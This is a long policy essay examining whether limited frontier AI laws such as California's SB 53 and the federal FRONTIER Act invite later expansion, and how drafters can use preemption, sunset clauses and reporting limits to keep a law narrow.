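SB 53 has probably mattered more as a base for later laws. It requires companies to write safety plans, so a later law need only require someone to check them. The Office of Emergency Services already receives incident reports, and AB 1 would let it suspend the models those reports describe. Gun owners who oppose a register have a similar fear, that the records will later be used to take their guns. SB 53 also established which companies count as large frontier developers, so legislators can reuse that definition in new bills instead of arguing for one.

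Newsom presents his proposals as an extension of California's existing laws, as a moderate who feared expansion would have predicted. This framing is only weak evidence that SB 53 caused the proposals, since politicians like to describe new policies as building on their earlier achievements.

WilmerHale notes that Connecticut and Virginia also have frameworks for independent AI verification, and legislators in Ohio have proposed one. None of the three states had a law like SB 53 when Illinois passed its own. A state can therefore take the same step as SB 813 without a frontier disclosure law, although these states may have borrowed the idea from California's bill.

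If SB 53 had failed, California would probably still be considering stronger rules after the summer of 2026, though it might have started with a single large bill instead of adding to an existing law. SB 53 may have made stronger rules easier to write and pass, but it does not look like the main reason the state is considering them.

Even a modest increase in the chance of a broad law could have justified rejecting SB 53. The opponent in the earlier examples gains 2 from the limited law and loses 10 from the broad one. If the broad law had a 60% chance without SB 53, this opponent should have accepted SB 53 only if it raised that chance by less than about 7 percentage points. Nobody can tell from one state's history whether SB 53 raised it by 3 points or 15. A company that thought the new powers were likely could therefore still have had a reason to fight SB 53, though it had little reason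 to if it thought they were inevitable.

### Retreats in Colorado and the European Union

Two other AI laws have been weakened rather than expanded. In 2024 Colorado passed a law to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire or whether to approve a loan. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he had reservations and asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025, before companies had to comply, legislators postponed its start.

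The European Union similarly delayed parts of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, which also include hiring and credit decisions, were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments adopted that year moved most of them to December 2027 and gave makers of products such as medical devices until August 2028.

Both laws were broad from the start. They would have placed duties on a wide range of businesses, including many that only use AI, so legislators heard complaints from far more companies than the few that SB 53 covers. The retreats are therefore better evidence of how broad laws get narrowed than of whether limited laws get expanded.

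The subject of the law also seems to matter. The EU delayed its rules on hiring and lending, but its power to demand access to frontier models began on schedule in August 2026. The summer's incidents gave governments a reason to strengthen the rules on frontier models, but had little to do with bank lending.

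## Why has Congress not passed a limited frontier AI law?

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, limited or broad, even though members of both parties wrote several bills in 2026. Most early proposals would have imposed new federal duties on companies in exchange for reducing states' power to regulate AI. Industry groups disliked the duties, and many safety advocates refused to give up the state laws.

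### From a ban on state laws to a federal bill

In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the ban would have overridden every state law aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing." Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called ten years of preemption "too blunt." Safety advocates would have gained nothing in return for losing state laws, and the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

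The White House issued an executive order on a national AI policy in December 2025 and recommendations for a federal law in March 2026, but states kept passing their own laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state laws. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. On June 4, they and two more members of each party released a draft called the Great American AI Act.

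Its main duties resembled those of SB 53, and Bullock notes that it copied some of that law's transparency rules almost word for word. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents by the same deadlines as in California. They would also have had to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In return, states could not have regulated the development of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated their use.

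### Preemption as the price of a deal

A limited federal law that doesn't preempt state laws offers an AI company very little. The company would have to follow it along with the state laws, and any state could still pass something broader. Preemption would remove that risk, but it would also block action by state legislatures, which safety advocates see as their best chance of getting a broad law.

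Suppose a company and a safety group both think there is a 50% chance that a large state will pass a broad law. That law would cost the company 6 and be worth 8 to the group. A limited federal law would cost the company 1 and be worth 2 to the group. The table compares four options for Congress.

| What Congress does | Chance of a broad state law | Value to the company | Value to the safety group |
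|---|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Passes the limited law without preemption | 50% | −1 | 2 |
| Passes the limited law with broad preemption | 0% | 2 | −2 |
| Passes the limited law with narrow preemption | 30% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If both sides have enough allies to block a bill, Congress can pass only the last version. Both would be better off with it than with no bill, but the range of terms they would both accept is narrow. The company needs preemption to cut the chance of a broad state law by at least 17 percentage points, and the group will not accept a cut of more than 25 points.

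The deal can also fail because the two sides disagree about how courts will read a clause. If the company thinks the clause will cut the chance of later expansion by only 10 percentage points and the group thinks it will cut it by 40, both will reject the bill.

The June draft did not make clear which state laws it would override. It covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, a phrase Bullock could not find in any existing preemption law. Some commentators thought it would affect only the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to read it more broadly, and thought most of the AI safety groups opposing the draft would support it or stay neutral if its sponsors could rule out that reading. But Roll Call reported that Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another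 on marking AI-generated content.

Safety advocates were therefore the ones who feared that courts would expand the preemption clause. They also feared that Congress would never update the federal rules. Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, said the draft takes the states' floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling."

The three-year limit was a partial answer to Carson, since states would have regained their powers even if Congress did nothing more. But the limit applied only to preemption, so after three years companies would have had to follow both the federal rules and any laws the states passed next. This made the deal less valuable to them.

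Other opponents objected to what the draft already contained, whether or not a later Congress expanded it. The trade group NetChoice said the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The leaders of two labor unions called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, said federal preemption was a "non-starter."

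### The FRONTIER Act's narrower trade

More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The six sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23.

The act had three levels of duties, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

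- **All frontier developers**, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
- **Large developers**, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that they followed it.
- **Very large developers**, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also hire a licensed organization to judge whether their safety measures were good enough.

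The FRONTIER Act also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of danger. The June draft did not include this power, so the act was already closer to a broad law.

The act's sponsors limited how far an agency could expand it. The official in charge of the rules could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. King, who supports the act, thinks the ban on lowering them is a mistake, because companies may learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

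The preemption clause became narrower but permanent. States could not have added new duties on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, but they could have regulated development in other ways.

Bullock had called the June draft "net-negative as written," but he called the revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, also thought it was meaningfully better than the draft. These responses suggest that broad preemption had been a large part of what critics objected to. But the sponsors had also strengthened the audits and added the power to suspend models, so narrower preemption may not fully explain the warmer reception.

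ARI was less enthusiastic in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. It objected that preemption would start immediately, while the new system of outside assessments would take years to set up. It also warned that the preemption clause had no end date and that courts might apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers.

### The Senate's draft and Anthropic's

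In September, three senators were negotiating a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the talks. The draft would have given developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would have let the government block unsafe models, let companies challenge those decisions in federal court, and overridden state AI laws. The senators still disagreed about who should test the models, and they had not published a text.

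Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington, had proposed her own framework for frontier AI by early October. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, responded that a federal law would help consumers and companies only if it overrode state laws (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*).

Anthropic had also been circulating a draft, which Politico published on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department, and AI companies would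 have been allowed to pay them. The draft would have overridden some state laws.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were furious about the draft and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. If so, advocates had good reason to prefer no new law, whether or not the draft would have become a ceiling on regulation.

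### Stronger bills without preemption

By early December, three stronger proposals were available. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, a draft of the SAFE AI Act from three House members, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

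| Proposal | Main powers or duties | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban (2025) | None | Overrides laws aimed specifically at AI |
| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Safety plans, incident reports and licensed auditors | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Adds temporary orders to suspend a model | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
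| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty to prevent catastrophes and power to block models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Registered evaluators and a narrow power to block models | Overrides some laws |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluations and power to block models, but no binding safety standards | Keeps stronger laws |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government testing, binding standards, liability and limits on the pace of development | Keeps stronger laws |
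| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Keeps stronger laws |

The SAFE AI draft, which goes furthest, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. Its sponsors, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

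Hashim and colleagues describe it as the only bipartisan bill of the three. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Obernolte may have been willing to support federal rules only if they included preemption, but he may also have objected to other changes.

### How much of the delay does the fear explain?

The Senate's 2013 vote on background checks showed how many more votes a compromise needed. Congress has held no comparable vote on the frontier AI bills, so we have to judge the causes of delay from what members said and where the bills stalled.

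The fear of a ceiling did a lot to turn safety advocates against the June draft. But some of the dispute over preemption was about laws already in force, and did not depend on predicting what Congress would do next. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft gave up existing state protections as well as later ones.

Industry's case for preemption does involve the expansion of regulation, but by the states. Cruz warned of a chaotic patchwork of state laws, and American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft's preemption clause is meant to avoid fragmentation. But companies may also want a single rulebook because it is cheaper to follow, even if state laws never become stricter.

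Narrowing the preemption clause did not get the FRONTIER Act through Congress, which suggests other obstacles mattered too. One was committee work, since the Speaker sent the bill to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In late August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still asking for a committee session in September to amend and vote on it. After the attack on Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

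House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Party leaders largely control the floor schedule, and Bullock noted in July that neither Obernolte nor Trahan seemed to have their leaders' backing. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the delay, because the House passed a bill on data centers' energy costs the week of September 17. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

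Members also introduced narrower bills. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed monitoring how well AI models can do AI research on their own, according to his office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to report incidents and to be able to shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Neither bill has become law, though even a narrow bill with sponsors from both parties can fail for the same reasons most bills do.

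President Trump could veto anything that passes. After the midterms, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the administration's preference for light regulation would force the new Congress to moderate its plans. That preference is now less clear. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An administration that took these steps without a new law might sign one, or it might prefer to keep its freedom to act.

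The midterms gave some members a reason to wait. Democrats who expected to gain seats could hope for better terms in January, when their party takes control of both chambers. Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends that month. The December proposals are therefore partly starting positions for negotiations in the next Congress, and their sponsors may have to give up some of their demands.

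The effect of campaign money is harder to judge. ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts in early June urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. She released the draft anyway, then narrowed its preemption clause seven weeks later. The ads may have influenced her, as may the state legislators' letter and the detailed criticism from groups that wanted a better bill.

Fear of expansion therefore explains the fight over the June draft well, since each side worried about what the other's preferred legislature would do later. It explains the months after July less well. By then the sponsors had addressed much of the objection to preemption, but the bill still had to get through two committees, get time on the floor, win 60 votes in the Senate and be signed by the president. Bullock, who admired the FRONTIER Act, called passing a law like it "a pretty heavy lift."

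### Did waiting serve the opponents?

Waiting has worked well so far for safety advocates who opposed the June draft. They can now support bills that give the federal government stronger powers and do not override stronger state laws. If Congress had passed the June draft that summer, its preemption clause would probably have blocked, until mid-2029, much of what California is now considering, including limits on computing power for frontier research.

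Industry opponents seem to have made a mistake by waiting. They rejected a bill that required plans, reports and audits but would have limited state regulation for three years. The current proposals would let the government block their models and give the companies no protection from stronger state laws.

Companies also lacked legal safeguards against the federal government. Bullock points out that the June export order gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would have given a company an expedited hearing and a right to go to court. It would also have made its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a statute, officials had to use powers Congress had written for other purposes, and companies had less idea what to expect.

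But the December bills do not show that accepting the June draft would have prevented stronger bills. The draft would have overridden state laws but left a later Congress free to add federal duties. The attack on Hugging Face, the resignations from AI companies and the Democratic victory in November would probably all have happened anyway, and they would have given legislators the same reasons to propose stronger rules.

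An existing limited law could have changed how legislators responded to proposals for a stricter one. Some might have said that the new auditors needed more time, as people who fear that limited laws block stricter ones would predict. A limited law can also forestall a broader one by making the status quo more acceptable. But incident reports and audits might have given Congress better evidence of danger, and CAISI's new staff might have helped write a stricter law sooner.

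By the earlier test, an industry opponent was right to reject the draft if accepting it would have made an otherwise unlikely broad federal law much more likely. If a broad law was probably coming anyway, accepting the draft was better, especially since it also offered protection from state laws. December's stronger bills make it more plausible that a broad law was already likely, but nobody in June could have known what would happen that summer.

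Safety advocates now have better bills but still no federal law, so it is also too early to say that they won by waiting. Bullock argues that the government needs years of practice to regulate complex technology well and should start soon, even with an imperfect law. The FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write its main rules, so if Congress had passed it in September 2026, those rules would have been due in March 2027. Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, that would be December 2028, 21 months after the weaker bill's main rules would have been due.

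## What can drafters do to keep a law limited?

The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Drafters have many other ways to make a law harder to expand. These work better against courts and agencies than against a later legislature, which can undo all of them.

### Why a legislature cannot bind its successors

American courts hold that neither Congress nor a state legislature may bind its successors. An Ohio law "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, but in 1879 the US Supreme Court held that this did not bind later legislatures. Connecticut's highest court calls this rule "a fundamental principle of majoritarian democracy and legislative sovereignty," according to CT Mirror (2025).

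If two statutes conflict, the later one prevails. Congress sometimes tries to limit this rule by requiring later laws to mention the earlier one. In 2009 it required any new exemption from the Freedom of Information Act to cite a specific provision of that act. It then renewed, without the citation, a budget rule that kept data on traced guns secret. In December 2020 one federal appeals court held that the renewed rule did not count as an exemption, and another held that it did, according to Notice & Comment's *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”*. Justice Antonin Scalia had written in 2005 that a later Congress need not use a "magical password." A citation requirement cannot stop legislators from changing an earlier law, but it may make them notice that they are doing so.

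*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues that the courts are wrong. Posner and Vermeule imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either the ban or the two-thirds rule. They find nothing in the Constitution against such a law and see several uses for it. A government could borrow more cheaply if its successors needed two-thirds of the votes to default. Legislators could also make deals with one another that they cannot make now because nobody trusts the promises. If they are right, a legislature could solve the commitment problem behind the fear of expansion.

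Posner and Vermeule also point out that everyone accepts sunset clauses, which they call the "mirror image" of clauses that forbid repeal. An opponent could reply that a later legislature can renew an expiring law by an ordinary vote. They answer that this assumes an ordinary vote must always be enough, which is the point in dispute.

But Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce these clauses, and Sterk (2003) argues that this omission makes their case incoherent. Without enforcement, a worried moderate would still depend on successors choosing to obey. They also concede that a later legislature could try to get around the bicycle ban, for example by ordering the park police to ignore cyclists. Successors who wanted a broad AI law could more simply leave the limited law alone and pass a second one, unless the first had somehow forbidden all future laws on the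 subject.

Some laws last without any special clause. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) gives the example of Social Security, which President Franklin Roosevelt designed so that its supporters could defend it. The paper adds that an emissions-trading program could create interest groups with a stake in preserving and expanding climate regulation. A drafter who fears expansion can therefore avoid creating an agency or an auditing industry that would gain from a broader law.

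### Nine ways to limit a law

The legislature that passed a law can remove any of the protections in the table. Some can also fail without a new vote.

| Device | Expansion it hinders | How it can fail without a new law | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed definitions | Courts or agencies widen coverage | Technology changes who meets the definition | Coverage becomes outdated |
| No delegated rulemaking | An agency adds duties or companies | The agency issues "advice" that companies dare not ignore | Small corrections need a new law |
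| Review that ends in recommendations | An agency acts on its own findings | It cannot, though the findings may encourage a new law | Legislators may ignore good advice |
| Capped penalties | Officials seek ever larger fines | Officials count more violations | Rich companies may just pay |
| No private lawsuits | Many plaintiffs bring vague terms to court | People sue under other laws | Violations go unpunished if officials are busy |
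| Limits on using filed information | Agencies use filings for other regulation | Agencies rely on exceptions | Officials may be unable to act on what they learn |
| Sunset clause | A law keeps growing indefinitely | It cannot, since only a new law can extend it | A useful law may lapse |
| Inseverability clause | A court removes a limit but leaves the duties | A court declines to follow the clause | One lawsuit can end the whole law |
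| Preemption | Lower governments add stricter rules | Courts read the clause narrowly | Lower governments cannot fill gaps |

SB 53 has several of these protections, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. Its thresholds are numbers, such as 10^26, so judges have little room to add smaller companies. It also excludes some risks by name, such as those from information that is already public. But another clause tells courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes, so a judge could read a phrase such as "materially contribute" broadly. California's Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way when it extended CEQA to private projects. A drafter who wanted to keep the law limited would leave out the clause on liberal construction.

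SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services only a narrow power to write rules. The office can let companies follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. The Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and can recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. An official recommendation may still help advocates of a broader law, who can also cite the act's findings. Legislators wrote there that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time."

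A low cap on fines can prevent one kind of expansion but encourage another. Legislators lowered the cap in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more. If one of them openly broke the law and paid the fine, voters might demand a harsher law, as in Volokh's example of a mildly enforced marijuana ban.

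Only the Attorney General can sue to collect fines under SB 53, which avoids the many private lawsuits that helped CEQA grow but makes enforcement depend on one official's budget and priorities. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can still sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, so judges will get some chances to interpret the law's terms.

### Limits on what officials may do with information

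A drafter can also restrict what officials do with the information they collect, as Congress did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from liability when they share data about hacking threats with the government or one another. Sharing is voluntary, so companies would have withheld data if they had expected regulators to use it against them.

The text published by GovInfo bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the shared data "to regulate, including an enforcement action," a company's lawful activities. But the copy on Justia shows an exception for regulators whose authority specifically concerns preventing cybersecurity threats. The limit is therefore weakest for the agencies with the most reason to want stricter cybersecurity rules.

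A later Congress could remove the limit, just as it could have repealed the 2013 amendment's ban on a gun registry. The limit still helps in the meantime, because an agency that wants to use the data for something else has to ask Congress or risk losing in court.

### Sunset clauses cut both ways

The Senate's 60-vote rule normally protects a law from repeal. If the law has a sunset clause, the same rule lets 41 senators end it by blocking its renewal. This appeals to someone who fears expansion, because a law that grows too much will expire unless most of Congress still wants it.

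The same 41 senators could instead demand something in return for renewal, such as a broader law. In a 1790 letter quoted by Posner and Vermeule, James Madison warned that if laws expired regularly, "the most violent struggles" would follow between people who wanted to revive the old rules and people who wanted to change them.

The 2015 information-sharing law shows how an expiration date can go wrong. Its sponsors gave it ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025, despite support from both parties. Companies went without its legal protections for six weeks, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). Congress restored the law, let it lapse again at the end of January 2026, and revived it a few days later in a spending act. That act applied retroactively to the original expiration date and extended the law until September 30, 2026, according to *Congress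 Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that another spending bill then moved the date to December 11.

The main obstacle to a longer renewal was Rand Paul, the Republican who chaired the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He wanted to add a provision against government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The provision had little to do with sharing data about hackers. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the law with a federal cybersecurity agency that has the same initials.

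On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal of the cyber information-sharing law in the annual defense bill. Only the House version had one (Starks 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On December 8, House members introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the law only to March 19, 2027 (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

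Some supporters also see renewal as a chance to widen the law. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that Congress should first renew the law unchanged for a few years. Legislators could then add new kinds of information, including data on distillation attacks, which copy an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Daniel had not seen much change in how existing members shared information, but he thought uncertainty about renewal might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

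Business groups are fighting to keep this law because it protects their members. They would have little reason to fight for a law that required their members to publish safety plans, so such a law would be more likely to expire under a sunset clause.

An unrelated dispute also disrupted the renewal of Section 702, which lets the government collect foreign intelligence without a warrant. In June 2026, Democrats opposed extending it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*. The authority then expired, but Matishak reports that surveillance can continue until March 2027 under the program's last annual court certification. Opponents who rely on a sunset clause should therefore check whether activities authorized under the law can continue after it expires.

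### Dean Ball's package

In 2025, Dean Ball combined several of these devices in a draft federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). It would have created two disclosure duties:

- **Safety plans.** Companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
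- **Model specifications.** Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would publish how they intend their models to behave, if minors might use them. So would developers of language models designed mainly for children.

In exchange, states could not have placed new duties on AI developers concerning pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health for three years. They could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Ball called the disclosures "as modest a cost" as companies could hope for in return for three years of preemption.

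The draft protects companies less than it seems to. The bar on state laws would expire after three years, but the disclosure duties would remain "in perpetuity." The bar also covers only four areas. These include disclosure rules like SB 53's, but a state could apparently still require developers to build a shutdown switch, as SB 1047 would have done.

The draft also gives the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) some room to expand the duties. The FTC could write "necessary and appropriate" rules, as long as they were narrowly tailored. Those rules could include guidance from the Commerce Department, so voluntary advice could become binding.

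Finally, Ball's draft, like SB 53, has an ordinary severability clause, which keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part. If a court struck down the draft's bar on state laws, companies would still have to publish the documents but would lose the protection they got in return. An inseverability clause would void both parts if a court struck down either. But then a state that overturned the bar would also free companies from their disclosure duties, and a company that overturned the duties would lose its protection from state laws.

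Ball could have made the bargain more even by giving both halves the same expiration date. Companies would then have known they would not be left with the duties alone, though safety advocates would have had to fight for the disclosures again three years later.

SB 53 also uses preemption, but only against local governments. It overrides city and county rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California cannot stop New York or Illinois from passing stricter laws.

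### Laws that cannot grow cannot keep up

Successors who cannot widen a rule also cannot adapt it as the technology changes. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) describes how making any law hard to change helps people plan but frustrates later majorities. With AI, even the people who wanted a narrow law may soon find that it covers the wrong models.

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of approval before release. But it notes that AI training efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the abilities of a 10^26-operation model four years later with one-eighth of the computing power. The new model would fall far below the law's threshold, though the law would still cover the older model with the same abilities. The foundation therefore wants California to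 keep updating its definition of covered models.

As ARI pointed out, California can update its law much more easily than Congress can. Fixed numbers in a federal law's definitions are therefore a stronger guarantee that the law will stay limited, but they are also harder to revise if they become outdated.

Drafters can let an agency change some parts of a law and fix others in the statute. For example, they could let the agency lower the computing threshold but keep a minimum revenue of $500 million in the statute. The law could then still cover models as they become more efficient, without reaching start-ups. This would reassure someone who worries about small companies, but not a large developer that expects the agency to demand more from it. That developer would care more about a fixed list of duties than a fixed threshold.

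A law that is too rigid may also cause the expansion its drafters feared. If officials cannot make a small correction after an accident, legislators may replace the whole law while the public is alarmed. If SB 53 had let officials update its list of reportable incidents, California could have covered hacks like those of summer 2026 without amending the law, though there would still have been pressure for shutdown powers.

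## How should a disclosure or incident-reporting law be written if expansion is feared?

A law that only requires companies to report accidents places little burden on them, but it gives the government new information, which Volokh lists among the things that can make a later law easier to adopt. Drafters can restrict who uses the reports and for what, but keeping legislators from learning from them would defeat the law's purpose.

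### Why reporting laws attract the fear

If companies report a series of dangerous failures, legislators will want rules to prevent more of them. The office that collects the reports is then an obvious place to put new powers. California's AB 1, for example, would let the office that receives incident reports suspend a model.

Courts could also give a reporting law more force without a new statute. Someone suing over harm from an AI model could use the developer's incident report as evidence that the developer knew about a fault. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, and the plaintiff could point to competitors' published safety plans to show what reasonable care looks like. If judges accepted that argument, a law that only required developers to publish safety plans would in effect require those plans to be good.

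Illinois has done something similar by statute. SB 315 lets the state fine a large developer for not following its own published plan, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers may respond by promising less in their plans.

Supporters like reporting laws because they want legislators to know more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised Governor Newsom that existing laws might be enough to deal with many reported problems, and that reviewing those laws could show where officials needed new authority. An opponent may see this advice as a plan for expansion, but it also describes how reports could make a new law unnecessary.

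Suppose there is a 30% chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to justify a broad law. Without reports, legislators can't tell whether the models are that dangerous, so the chance that they pass a broad law is 40% either way. With reports, the chance rises to 80% if the models are that dangerous and falls to 10% if they are not.

| Outcome | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
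| A broad law passes | 40% | 31% |
| A broad law passes but is unnecessary | 28% | 7% |
| A broad law is necessary but does not pass | 18% | 6% |

Reports make both mistakes rarer, and in this example they also make a broad law less likely. If the chance of serious danger were above 43%, reports would make one more likely. That should worry a company that would oppose the law even if the danger were real, but not someone who objects only to unnecessary laws.

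The example assumes that legislators interpret the reports correctly. Every incident report describes something that went wrong, so even a useful reporting system may alarm people. A year with few reports is reassuring only if companies are reporting honestly.

### The 2022 cyber reporting law

In 2015 Congress encouraged companies to share data about hacking threats but did not require them to report attacks. It passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 partly to fill that gap, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Someone who warned in 2015 that compulsory reporting would follow voluntary sharing would have been right, but the 2015 law may not have caused the 2022 one. A Senate committee justified CIRCIA by pointing out that no federal agency could see all the attacks on critical infrastructure, which would have been just as true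 without the 2015 law.

CIRCIA gives companies 72 hours to report a serious cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), the text in the U.S. Code, forbids officials to demand an incident report sooner than 72 hours. But Congress let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) decide which companies and incidents the law would cover, and CISA can revise those decisions later through ordinary rulemaking.

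CISA proposed its rule in April 2024. It would cover organizations in 16 sectors, such as energy and health care, if they are larger than a small business or meet criteria for their sector. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations and produce 210,525 reports over 11 years. It put the cost at $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the government.

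The rule would cost industry about $4,400 per organization over the whole period, or about $400 a year. At least a third of the organizations would never file a report, since there would be fewer reports than organizations. But all of them would have to learn what the rule required, which CISA expected to be industry's largest cost.

*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) describes public meetings in June 2026 at which many speakers asked CISA to stop using a company's size to decide whether the rule covered it. Other speakers expected a flood of unimportant reports, because the rule would apply to serious incidents even on systems unrelated to critical infrastructure. They also warned that collecting details of companies' defenses and unfixed weaknesses in one place would create a security risk.

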